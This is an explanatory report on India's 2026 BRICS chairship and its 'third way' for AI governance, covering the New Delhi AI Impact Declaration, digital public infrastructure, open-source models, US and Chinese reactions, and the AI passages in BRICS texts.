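# India's "third way" for AI governance and its 2026 BRICS chairship

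## What is BRICS, and what is meant by a "third way" for AI?

In 2026 India held the one-year chairship of BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. It hosted the global AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February and the BRICS leaders' summit there in September. India used the year to offer developing countries an approach to AI that would not tie them to either the United States or China. Many commentators called this approach a "third way". At the September summit, China's president, Xi Jinping, made a rival offer of a Chinese-led open-source AI community and membership of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had founded in Shanghai in July.

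Each summit produced a non-binding text known as the "New Delhi Declaration". The February text, the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact (AI Impact Declaration for short), deals only with AI. Mishra (2026), in *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, counts 88 countries and international organisations among its endorsers. The other text, the BRICS Declaration, is a general diplomatic statement that the BRICS leaders adopted on 12 September, and AI is one of its many subjects.

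### The members

An economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs coined the acronym BRIC in 2001 for four fast-growing economies, and their governments later adopted it. The four foreign ministers first met in 2006 and the leaders in 2009. South Africa's entry added the S. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2024 and Indonesia in January 2025, bringing the total to ten. BRICS Brasil's *About the BRICS*, an official page from Brazil's year in the chair, also lists Saudi Arabia as an eleventh member.

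Saudi Arabia's membership status is unclear. BRICS invited the kingdom in 2023, but two years later Dória and de Carvalho (2025) counted only ten full members in *Life After Expansion*, a paper for the South African Institute of International Affairs, because Riyadh had neither accepted nor declined. BRICS Brasil's *Frequently Asked Questions about the BRICS* gives the number of members as ten but lists eleven. The September summit did not settle the matter. India, the 2026 chair, counted eleven members and listed Saudi Arabia as a full member, while Saudi reports described the foreign minister, who led the delegation, as representing an invited country.

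BRICS also has ten partner countries: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Partners attend sessions of the summit and the foreign ministers' meetings and may endorse the declarations, but they have no vote and can attend other meetings only if the members agree.

According to BRICS Brasil, the eleven members have about half of the world's people and about 40 per cent of its output, adjusted for price differences. BRICS has no founding treaty, no budget of its own and no permanent secretariat.

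### How BRICS decides

BRICS makes decisions by consensus, which its leaders named as part of the "BRICS spirit" in the *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025). Consensus is hard to reach because the members include several pairs of rivals, which Asialink's *The BRICS at 20* lists as China and India, Iran and Saudi Arabia, and Egypt and Ethiopia. Even the founders disagree about the group's purpose. Brazil and India generally want to reform existing international institutions, while China and Russia want to challenge the US-led order.

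In practice, BRICS members reach consensus less by vetoing proposals than by looking for wording that everyone can accept. According to Dória and de Carvalho, when members disagree they leave some subjects out of their statements, such as the border dispute between India and China, and weaken the language on others. In 2025, for example, China and Russia would not endorse permanent seats for Brazil and India on the UN Security Council, so the leaders settled on support for the two countries' "aspirations" to a greater role at the UN. Members also postpone some decisions. In 2023 the leaders only asked finance ministers to consider payments in local currencies, but by 2025 they had a technical report and a fairly detailed set of aims.

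Suppose a draft declaration included the sentence "Members will submit their most capable AI models to outside testing before release." It would stay only if all eleven members accepted it. If one refused, negotiators could delete the sentence, weaken it to encourage voluntary testing, or send the question to a working group for another year. Even if the sentence stayed unchanged, no member would be legally required to test anything, and no BRICS office would check whether it had.

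The rule is somewhat less rigid than it sounds, because a member that objects alone risks isolation. Brazil had well-known reservations about enlarging the group, and India was also reluctant, but both gave way. According to Dória and de Carvalho, heads of state pressed Brazil until blocking the others would have isolated it, and the reluctant members got the partner category as a compromise.

### What the chair controls

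The presidency has so far rotated each calendar year in the order of the letters in BRICS. India's term in 2026 was its fourth, and China follows in 2027. The chair sets the theme and priorities, calls the meetings and hosts the summit. It also decides which non-members to invite, using the "Outreach" format for countries in its own region and "Plus" for countries elsewhere. Each government has a senior negotiator, called a sherpa, who gathers its ministries' views and guides the draft texts through to the leaders. As usual in summit diplomacy, negotiations start from the host's draft.

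India's theme as chair was "Building for Resilience, Innovation, Cooperation and Sustainability", under the motto "Humanity First". The sherpas held their first meeting in New Delhi on 9 and 10 February, according to StratNews Global's *India Sets Agenda for BRICS 2026* (2026), a week before the AI summit opened there. More than 350 BRICS meetings followed over the year, compared with the roughly 100 Brazil had planned for 2025.

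Brazil's year as chair is a fair guide to how much a chair can do. Brazil made AI governance one of its six priorities, and the leaders issued a separate statement on it. Brazil also made reform of BRICS itself a priority, but the leaders recorded only "ongoing efforts" and left the work to later chairs. A chair can get a subject discussed and often get a text agreed, but it cannot decide what the other ten members will accept or make them carry out the text. Its priorities lapse at the end of the year unless the next chair takes them up.

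When consensus fails altogether, BRICS can still issue a document, but with less authority. *India's opportunity to put BRICS back together* (Civilsdaily, 2026), an Indian exam-preparation article, traces this practice to a 2020 statement on COVID-19 under Russia's presidency. It reports that the same thing happened in May 2026, when the foreign ministers met in New Delhi and the newer members could not agree. A full declaration in September was therefore far from certain, and Iran and the United Arab Emirates were at odds over the war in the Gulf. *BRICS agrees to joint declaration in test of unity despite Mideast tensions* (Singh, Acharya and Sharma, 2026), a Reuters report, cites four unnamed sources who said that negotiators had agreed, after long consultations led by India, to condemn unilateral aggression by any country, probably without naming one. Members were able to agree on a declaration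 because its wording was again diluted.

### AI governance, open weights and compute

AI governance means the rules, policies, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. It ranges from laws backed by fines to technical standards and unenforced promises that companies make at summits.

A trained AI model consists largely of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and adapt it. Otherwise, users can reach the model only through the developer's own service or that of a firm it licenses. Politicians and journalists often call open-weight models "open-source", though strictly that term also requires the developer to disclose how it made the model. The difference matters to critics such as Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), whose essay for the AI Now Institute, *The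 India AI Impact Summit 2026*, warns of "openwashing", the use of a loose definition of openness to hide continuing dependence on large technology companies.

"Compute" means the chips and data centres needed to train and run a model. A country that downloads a model for free still needs compute to run it.

### The American and Chinese approaches

The American approach is usually described as leaving AI to private companies, which mostly keep their models proprietary, and regulating lightly or after the fact. The US government published an AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. At the February summit in New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected global AI governance outright. Mishra reports that he also urged other countries to build their own sovereign AI capability.

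The Chinese approach is described in similar terms as state-led, with industrial policy directing the technology and China exporting digital infrastructure through agreements that often carry political influence. China does want international arrangements for AI. It released its own Action Plan for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan (Kulkarni, 2025, *Navigating the US–China AI divide*), and founded WAICO a year later.

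Both sketches simplify real policy in the two countries, and they draw heavily on writers who were arguing for an Indian alternative. In a typical opinion piece, published by the Indian broadcaster NDTV in February 2026, a public-policy professional argues that the American model leaves governments dependent on a handful of firms and the Chinese model leaves them dependent on China. The piece presents India as the way to avoid both.

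### Who calls it a "third way"

The phrase "third way" was in use before the AI summit opened. In January, Deshmukh and colleagues wrote that India had positioned itself as a "third way", and on 19 January NRI Affairs published an opinion article titled *India could lead a third way in AI geo-governance* (2026). During the summit, a newspaper article by Uma Kalkar used the phrase in its headline. The blog post *A 'Third Way' for AI Governance* (2026), a friendly review of Kalkar's article, concluded that the third way was an aspiration and not yet a fully formed model. A New York Times report, which also ran in the Oman Observer as *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026), quoted Sushant Kumar Yaduka, who teaches public policy at an Indian university, describing India as a "third-way alternative". The journalist Mahendra Ved used the phrase in March in *How India is embracing AI,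 with its own "third way"* (2026), and Mishra used it in May.

All of these people are commentators, academics or reporters, whereas Indian officials used other terms. News On AIR's *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach* (2026) reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, spoke at Davos in January of a "techno-legal approach". He meant that technical tools, such as deepfake detectors accurate enough to stand up in court, should work alongside the law. IANS's *India pitches inclusive AI model rooted in sutras, chakras* reports that Vinay Mohan Kwatra, India's ambassador in Washington, talked of "sutras", "chakras" and a "blueprint". Some officials may have said "third way", but when a commentator writes that India "presents itself" as one, the label is most likely the commentator's own summary of what officials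 said in different terms.

The label also covers two different ideas. The NDTV author uses it mainly to mean technology that a state can adopt without becoming dependent on a company or a foreign power. The model is digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems that a country runs as public goods, such as India's identity system Aadhaar and its payments system UPI. India had signed cooperation agreements on such systems with more than twenty countries in two years. In January, Deshmukh and colleagues found it "still unclear" what the idea means for AI.

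*India's 'Third Way' for AI governance* (2026), a digest of Kalkar's article by Vision IAS, a coaching firm for civil-service candidates, describes the third way as a style of regulation. It also compares India with Europe and its compliance regime, so India's is strictly speaking a fourth way. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 put the spread and use of AI ahead of regulation. Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation* reports that Vaishnaw drew the same contrast with Europe, whose framework relies on laws and regulators.

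India's approach to regulation is fairly close to the American one. Under India's guidelines, regulators should avoid "compliance-heavy regimes", and Deshmukh and colleagues read them as swinging between faith in code and voluntary self-regulation. India does have some binding rules, including requirements to label AI-generated content and take down harmful material quickly. Still, its claim to a separate path is stronger for infrastructure than for regulation.

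### Strategic autonomy

The "third way" label reflects an older habit of Indian foreign policy. During the Cold War, India practised non-alignment, joining neither bloc. The present form of this policy is strategic autonomy, which means working with rival powers without joining any of their blocs. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said in Munich in February 2026 that India was "very much wedded" to strategic autonomy.

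The foreign-policy scholar Harsh Pant (2026), in *Freedom of Choice*, describes the change as a move from non-alignment to "multi-alignment". India now joins groupings on several sides rather than keeping its distance from the camps. It belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, and to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with China and Russia. India judges each grouping by what it delivers on a given issue, including technology, and would rather reform the existing international order than replace it. Pant therefore concludes that India has little interest in an anti-Western BRICS. In *Balancing The BRICS*, published a week after the summit, Pant (2026) still urged India to prevent the group from becoming anti-Western.

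Lizza Bomassi and Ummu Salma Bava reach a similar view from the European side in the European Union Institute for Security Studies' *Owning the middle* (2026). They note that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, received the heads of the European Council and Commission in January and was about to receive Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping in September, with much the same talk of resilience, technology and supply chains on both occasions. They argue that a country that moves between such groupings may be able to keep governments talking even when they disagree about nearly everything else. They published this the day before the summit opened, so they could only hope that India's chairship would achieve it.

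Strategic autonomy in this sense allows India to work with both the United States and China, and to be closer to one than the other. India was already chairing BRICS, which includes China and Russia, when it signed the Pax Silica Declaration during the week of its own AI summit. The declaration is an American-led initiative to protect supply chains for AI and advanced chips. Signing it was normal for a multi-aligned government, though it would have been awkward for a strictly non-aligned one.

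## What did India propose at its AI Impact Summit in February 2026?

The AI Impact Summit ran in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February. It was the fourth in a series of global AI summits, after Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, and the first in a developing country. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, puts attendance at about 600,000. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives half that figure and describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". India made proposals in several places, including the prime minister's speech and ministers' remarks, but the AI Impact Declaration is the text that many other governments endorsed.

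### The declaration and its seven pillars

The declaration opens with a Sanskrit motto, "Sarvajan Hitaya, Sarvajan Sukhaya", which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". India organized the summit around three themes, or "sutras" (people, planet and progress), and seven pillars, or "chakras", each with its own working group. In the declaration, governments acknowledge a general aim under each pillar and then mention one or more initiatives.

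| Pillar | What governments acknowledge | Initiatives they mention |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | AI needs digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity, and all countries need affordable access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide use of AI can drive development, and open-source applications can help "where appropriate" | Global AI Impact Commons, a voluntary collection of AI uses for others to copy |
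| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks all matter | Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary store of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a voluntary guidance note |
| Science | Researchers in all countries need better access to AI infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions, also voluntary |
| Access for social empowerment | Countries can work together to bring AI services to all parts of society | An unnamed voluntary platform for exchanging knowledge |
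| Human capital | Workers, officials and the public need AI skills | Voluntary principles on reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI uses a growing amount of energy and natural resources, so efficient systems matter | Voluntary guiding principles and a playbook on infrastructure |

Governments "take note of" most of these initiatives, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without committing anyone to it. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in under a thousand words, and applies it to every initiative except the two playbooks, which are reference guides. A government that endorses the declaration does not have to pass a law, pay into a fund, share chips or publish a model.

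The Global AI Impact Commons is one of the more concrete initiatives. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it opened with more than 80 case studies from over 30 countries. Each entry uses a standard format to list a project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms. Singh and a co-author argue that its modest requirements and a shared common-law tradition make it easy to copy in Africa, where it is now being tested. Carnegie India helped the working group behind the Commons, so its scholars were likely to be favourable, but they warn that without permanent funding and staff the Commons could become an unreliable archive. They also suggest adding projects that failed.

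The Trusted AI Commons has also had some follow-up. The OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs' Summary Statement 2026* (2026) lists a contribution to it among the plans of the council of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group.

### What the long list of endorsers means

By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list has since grown to 92, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations fund for rural development. It includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and all 27 EU members. South Africa is the only one of the eleven BRICS members not on the list. Only twelve African countries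 are on it, and Nigeria is not among them.

India got the United States and the United Kingdom to endorse a summit text a year after both had refused to in Paris. They probably endorsed it mainly because it contained so little to object to. The text avoids the subjects governments had quarrelled over and never uses the words "safety" or "governance". Its voluntary wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement was not binding either. Singh and colleagues instead take the breadth of support as proof that a developing country can set the terms of a major negotiation on technology.

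The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI attracted far less support. Governments could endorse it separately, and Singh and colleagues count only 25 countries and organisations that did. The charter is voluntary and some governments may simply not have got round to endorsing it, but endorsing a charter is also a much bigger step than noting it. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology* (2026) summarises an article in which two officials of the government's IndiaAI programme explain the idea behind "democratic diffusion". They want developing countries to have enough compute and data to become "AI makers" rather than "AI takers".

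India could have asked for more in the summit declaration. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, written before the summit, proposed a clause committing signatories to open-weight models, culturally representative datasets and responsible licences. The final declaration contains no such commitment. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated six days before the opening, is almost identical to the final version, so the summit itself changed little of the wording.

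### What Modi asked for

In his speech on 19 February, Modi set out a vision for AI under the acronym MANAV, a Hindi word for "human" (PMINDIA, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate AI. Modi used "national sovereignty" to mean that data belongs to those who generate it.

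Modi also contrasted India with countries and companies that treat AI as a strategic asset and develop it in secret. He wanted code to be open and shared, and AI to be a "Global Common Good". To deal with deepfakes, he called for global standards, watermarks and authenticity labels, which he compared to nutrition labels.

The declaration contains no labels, no global standards and no rule about who owns data. Indian politicians have sometimes conflated what India wanted with what other countries endorsed. In The Sangai Express' *From Panini to the AI stack*, the minister Hardeep Puri credits the declaration with insisting on data sovereignty, but the text has only general phrases about respecting national sovereignty and laws. Puri also mentions a proposed global "Compute Bank", modelled on India's subsidised access to AI chips, but the declaration does not include it.

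### The digital public infrastructure argument

India's most distinctive idea is to treat AI as it treated identity and payments. Aadhaar is a twelve-digit identity number linked to a person's biometric and demographic data. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the agency that runs Aadhaar had generated more than 1.4 billion numbers by 2025. A bank or ministry can check a person's identity against Aadhaar instead of building its own register.

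The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is a shared system for moving money between bank accounts. The National Payments Corporation of India piloted it in 2016, and by late 2025 it carried more than 20 billion transactions a month. In an example from CASI, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for the study of India, an ICICI Bank customer who uses Google Pay can instantly pay a State Bank of India customer who uses Paytm. The banks and apps need no separate agreement because they all connect to UPI. A hundred banks would need 4,950 links to connect every pair directly, but with a shared system each bank needs only one.

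*Decoding DPI*, a monograph from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, compares this arrangement to a railway. The government lays the track, shared building blocks work like the signals, and companies and public bodies run the trains.

India proposes to apply the design to AI in two ways. The simpler is to run AI services on its existing systems. In remarks reported in *India's DPI-AI Convergence* (2026), Modi said Aadhaar and UPI succeeded because they were open, interoperable and built for scale from the start. He argued that AI on top of them could improve governance and direct welfare to the right people. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma* (2026), Varma, who was Aadhaar's chief architect, added that India's digital systems suit AI technically because they produce records that software can read, with cryptographic signatures that let it check who issued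 them.

A farmer might, for example, ask for a loan by voice in Marathi. Bhashini, a government language service, would handle the speech; it already connects to Aadhaar and UPI, according to ThePrint. Aadhaar would confirm the farmer's identity, and India's Account Aggregator system would pass bank records to the lender with the farmer's consent. An AI model could then help assess the application, and the lender could pay out the loan through UPI.

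The more ambitious plan is to turn the resources needed for AI into shared infrastructure. Vaishnaw told the summit that the government was working on a "UPI-like" system on which many AI models could run, according to Deccan Chronicle's *After UPI Success, India Plans Public Digital Infrastructure for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper from the office of the government's principal scientific adviser, gives the most detailed account, but it is not formal policy.

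Jain would start with directories, common descriptions of datasets, and standard ways of applying for access, so that a small company could find out which data and chips were available and how to get them. Later stages would let users draw on data held by different organisations, with consent where needed, and would coordinate computing capacity across providers. Parts of this already exist. A government portal rents out more than 38,000 AI chips for under 100 rupees an hour, less than half the usual global price, and a national repository held 5,722 datasets and 251 models in December 2025.

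### Where the analogy fails

The comparison with UPI works fairly well for AI services that use India's existing systems, but much less well for AI models themselves, mainly because of cost. A payment protocol is a set of rules and some software, so another country can copy the design cheaply, and each extra payment costs very little. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, takes enormous amounts of compute to train, and its developer has to train a new one when competitors catch up. Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

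A country that uses open-weight models avoids the cost of training them but still has to pay to run them. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, praised Indian AI services for running on open public infrastructure "at near zero cost", according to Biometric Update's *Will India's success with population-scale digital infrastructure translate to AI* (2026). That phrase fairly describes the infrastructure but not the models. Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder who led the creation of Aadhaar, also sees UPI-style open networks as the way to spread AI, but he thinks the cost of running models must first fall dramatically, according to the news report *Nilekani* (2026).

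Models are also harder to swap than banks. A hundred rupees is worth the same whichever bank sends it, but two models may give a patient different advice. SuperKalam's *The next DPI* (2026), an exam-preparation summary of a newspaper article, describes a proposed "Unified Intelligence Interface" that would give users standard access to many models, much as UPI does for banks. This would make it easier to change supplier, but it could not establish which advice was right. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), India's systems already make information readable to AI and let AI act on it, but the means of verifying the results "remains to be built".

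India's existing infrastructure is also less open than Modi's speech suggests. *DPI*, by the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in, points out that most of it remains closed-source. CASI warns that shared systems built to encourage competition may themselves become monopolies. Separate bodies run the different layers, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that none is accountable for the whole. A country that borrowed the Indian design would also have to solve these problems.

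On cost, supporters reasonably argue that most public services do not need a frontier model. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, good digital infrastructure reduces how capable a model must be, because the surrounding systems supply much of the structure and checking. Brookings likewise praises India for using AI to improve public services in 22 languages rather than trying to build everything itself. This argument is convincing for a service that explains a government form in Marathi, but less convincing for scientific research, where a weaker model may be of little use. Jain also warns against presenting digital public infrastructure as a solution to every problem in AI.

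### Open-source AI at the summit

Modi's call for shared code had plenty of support at the summit, but for different reasons. *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Mittal, 2026) reviewed ten public discussions for Carnegie India. Some speakers saw openness as a way to spread useful AI across the Global South, though others feared it would distract from shortages of talent and infrastructure. Some hoped that middle powers could use open models and research to catch up with the United States and China. Others wanted common technical standards so that AI systems in different countries could work together safely.

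Mittal thinks this range of motives helps explain why so many governments accepted the declaration's line on open source. It also means their agreement is fairly shallow. A government can support open models to depend less on American companies, while Kratsios can recommend American open-source models to the same government.

Speakers came closest to a practical plan when discussing tools for testing AI. They generally agreed that developing countries would save money by sharing open-source tests and software for finding a model's weaknesses. Existing tests often miss failures in less widely used languages or particular local settings. Speakers also warned that a company can use open tools to find a flaw and then keep it secret. Testing tools fit India's infrastructure argument better than frontier models do because, like a payment protocol, they are cheap to copy.

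Participants accepted that openness has limits. Sharing software does not remove the cost of chips and data centres, and few governments can afford to build every part of an AI system themselves. Participants also worried about misuse, because people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Maintainers of open-source projects complained of a flood of poor AI-written code.

Mittal describes India's policy as consistently favourable to open source, especially in public procurement. But the government restricted versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek hosted in China, mainly because they stored data there. In private, Indian policymakers treated the model itself as useful evidence that a country could develop AI with limited resources.

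### The American and Chinese reactions

Kratsios rejected global AI governance on 20 February, before the declaration was released, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that governance had to be local because countries have different needs, and that international bureaucracies would slow adoption. He also accused forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of spreading "a general atmosphere of fear".

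Kratsios also used his speech to encourage countries to buy American technology. He defined AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology", called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country, and said that countries could achieve "strategic autonomy", a term from India's own foreign policy, while adopting AI rapidly. The United States promised new financing for developing countries, technical volunteers through the Peace Corps, and a program to include partner countries' companies in American export packages. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists an under secretary of commerce among the delegates.

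The United States then endorsed the declaration, which creates no regulator or international rules for Kratsios to reject. Brookings reads the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new governing bodies.

China also endorsed the text, but one attendee quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* said Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. ThePrint's *How China sees Delhi AI Summit* (2026), a column by Sana Hashmi of the Taiwan Asia Exchange Foundation, surveys a selection of opinions from Chinese journalists and social-media commentators. It does not show what the Chinese government thought.

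Many of these commentators saw India as trying to become a third pole beside the United States and China. They read its invitation to Beijing as a balancing move, since India had just reached an agreement with Washington. Some welcomed the summit as a challenge to Western dominance of AI governance. One noted that the split between closed American models and open Chinese ones gave India some diplomatic flexibility.

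Chinese observers were more doubtful about India's technology. One commentator placed India well short of even the second tier of AI powers and behind Japan and South Korea in industrial development. Another said India depends on others for computing power, has poor access to high-quality data and lacks depth in research. They argued that an Indian style of AI governance would not by itself make India the equal of the two leaders. Hashmi concludes that Chinese observers regarded the summit "more as positioning than breakthrough".

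## What did BRICS agree on AI under India's chairship?

During India's 2026 chairship, BRICS governments agreed that AI is a great opportunity for development and that countries should cooperate to make it safe and widely accessible. They did not agree on any new rules, fund or institution for AI. The group's only detailed text on AI dates from July 2025, when Brazil was chair. The foreign ministers addressed AI again in May 2026, and the leaders did so in September, both much more briefly.

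### The Rio statement of July 2025

At their summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 and 7 July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Its 21 short guidelines cover only non-military uses of AI, which excludes autonomous weapons. In their main declaration, the leaders highlighted the AI statement and a similar text on climate finance.

The leaders wanted the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance. They wrote that governments must avoid fragmentation and duplication "at all costs", because a growing number of separate initiatives could widen inequalities between countries and make global governance less legitimate. They accepted that regional bodies, and groups that include companies and researchers, could complement the UN's work.

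The leaders were just as firm about national sovereignty, and supported every country's right to set its own AI rules, protect its data and develop its own technology. This is in tension with their warning in the same statement against regulatory fragmentation. If India required a visible label on AI-generated video and Brazil required a hidden watermark, both would be exercising that right, but a small company selling in both countries would have to meet two sets of rules. To address this, the leaders proposed shared technical standards that allow different national systems to work together. They wanted public bodies, standards organisations and specialised UN agencies to help write the standards, and did not want them to keep small companies or developing countries out of the market.

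Much of the statement concerns access. BRICS leaders called for cooperation to help countries obtain AI technology and its "critical components", and for removing financial barriers to research. They wanted fair competition and better access to good data. They also wanted copyright protection against unauthorised use by AI developers, and fair payment for copyright owners.

The leaders encouraged open-source development because it would help countries build their own skills and let outside researchers inspect and audit AI systems. They also encouraged open "foundational models", general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks, provided these were specialised and used resources efficiently. But they encouraged open source only "in line with national policies and priorities", so a government that prefers to keep its models closed can still support the statement.

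The Brazilian text also discusses digital public infrastructure, which India was already promoting abroad. The leaders wrote that government services built on such infrastructure could help bring people into the digital economy. They mentioned multilateral development banks as one way to reduce infrastructure gaps between countries.

The leaders also addressed risks including biased systems, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, job losses and AI's use of energy and water. They worried that relying too heavily on AI might make people worse at thinking for themselves. They asked for independent audits to detect bias and wanted humans to keep ultimate authority over AI. In one guideline, they advised prudence about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Their main concern was that AGI "in the hands of a few actors" could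 increase inequality and create new forms of dependence.

The leaders promised much less than the guidelines recommend. They said they would "seek to adopt" a common position, promote their approach in international forums, and help get two UN bodies working: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. Otherwise they mostly listed what governments should do, without a deadline or any means of checking. For example, one member could pass a law requiring outside auditors to test recruitment software, another could publish a voluntary checklist, and both could say they were following the guideline on bias.

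In a joint media statement in September 2025, BRICS ministers repeated their commitment to implementing the Rio decisions, including the AI statement. India therefore took over the chair with a broad text already in place. Judging by the 2026 texts, it mostly moved the discussion towards its own priorities rather than trying to turn some of the guidelines into a programme of work.

### The foreign ministers' text of May 2026

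The foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May. Their *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) has 63 paragraphs, two of which deal mainly with AI. In the longer one, the ministers recognise AI as an "immense opportunity" for growth and sustainable development. They call international cooperation essential to a fair and prosperous future, especially for the Global South, and commit to implementing the Rio statement.

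The aims the ministers list for that cooperation closely follow India's February summit. They include access to AI resources, energy efficiency, science and innovation, trustworthy technology, and "economic growth and social good". Five of the summit's seven pillars are recognisable in the list, and the last phrase is the name of one. The Rio statement includes much of the same content in different words. The new wording is almost certainly India's, since the host prepares the first draft. The list omits the pillars on social empowerment and human capital, although the ministers note in the other AI paragraph that AI is creating some jobs and displacing others.

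India had less success with its proposals. The ministers congratulated it on the summit but mentioned none of the initiatives launched there, such as the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI or the Global AI Impact Commons. They also did not connect AI with digital public infrastructure, which appears much earlier in the document, among the chair's priorities that the ministers merely "recognised". On this point, the text agreed under India's chairship is weaker than the one agreed under Brazil's. India may have decided that the link was not worth negotiating over, or other members may have resisted it.

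In the AI paragraphs, the ministers used "governance" only in the names of other texts and events. This fits India's preference in February for talking about access and use. They did include "safety", a word that does not appear in the AI Impact Declaration.

The ministers gave the UN no role in the AI paragraphs and did not mention open source. BRICS had not lost interest in the UN, however. Three paragraphs after the main one on AI, the ministers underscored the UN's central role in discussions of digital security. They also promised to implement the Rio statement, which left its guidelines on the UN and open source in force, but a government seeking grounds to act on either would have to cite that older text.

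Directly after congratulating India in the AI paragraph, the ministers acknowledged China's World AI Conference in Shanghai, and its high-level meeting on AI governance, for strengthening cooperation "for good and for all". They described Shanghai's contribution as already made and said India's summit "will contribute", though the difference in tense may be an accident of drafting. Even as chair, India could not use a BRICS text to present New Delhi as the only place where developing countries discuss AI.

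### Why May produced only a chair's statement

Every minister agrees to every sentence of a joint statement. A chair's statement is weaker because the host issues it on its own authority and can record disagreements. The ministers disagreed in May because of the war in the Gulf, not AI. India reported "differing views among some members" on the Middle East, and marked two other paragraphs, on Gaza and on the Red Sea and Yemen, with a note that one member had reservations.

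Neither paragraph on AI has such a note. India wrote both in the usual form of an agreed text ("The Ministers recognized"), and the September declaration repeated some of the wording, so all the members probably accepted the AI passages in May. But the document's status applies to all of it, so a dispute about the Middle East also reduced the authority of the AI passages. The practical loss was small because their strongest commitment was to implement the Rio statement, which the leaders had adopted by consensus and the ministers had already reaffirmed.

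Al Jazeera reported that BRICS had failed to issue a joint statement, while TV BRICS's *BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs adopt joint statement* presented the document's 63 points as a coordinated position. Al Jazeera was right about the document's form, and TV BRICS was roughly right about most of its contents, including AI. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* overstated the result, since two paragraphs on AI and a few on digital technology do not amount to a strategy.

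### The BRICS Declaration of September 2026

The leaders adopted the BRICS Declaration by consensus on 12 September after negotiations over the differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026). The declaration therefore has the standing that the May document lacked, though it is no more legally binding.

AI takes up little of the declaration. The text has 140 paragraphs, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni* (2026), whose headline mentions Palestine, Cuba and local currencies. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave AI a single sentence in its English report, Zhang's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). An Indian report, webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026), calls AI a "key pillar"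 of the declaration. That overstates AI's role, although the report's full headline also mentions health and energy, which suggests that AI comes up in more than one place.

The fullest account of the AI passage is Xinhua's long Chinese summary, which the People's Daily website published as 人民网's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026). AI appears in the chapter on economic growth, not the one on global governance. The leaders recognise that AI offers huge opportunities for growth and sustainable development. They call its use for growth and social welfare essential to a just and prosperous future, above all for the Global South. They also acknowledge the Shanghai conference in much the same terms as the ministers did in May. webindia123 adds that they called for international cooperation to keep AI "safe, secure, inclusive and reliable".

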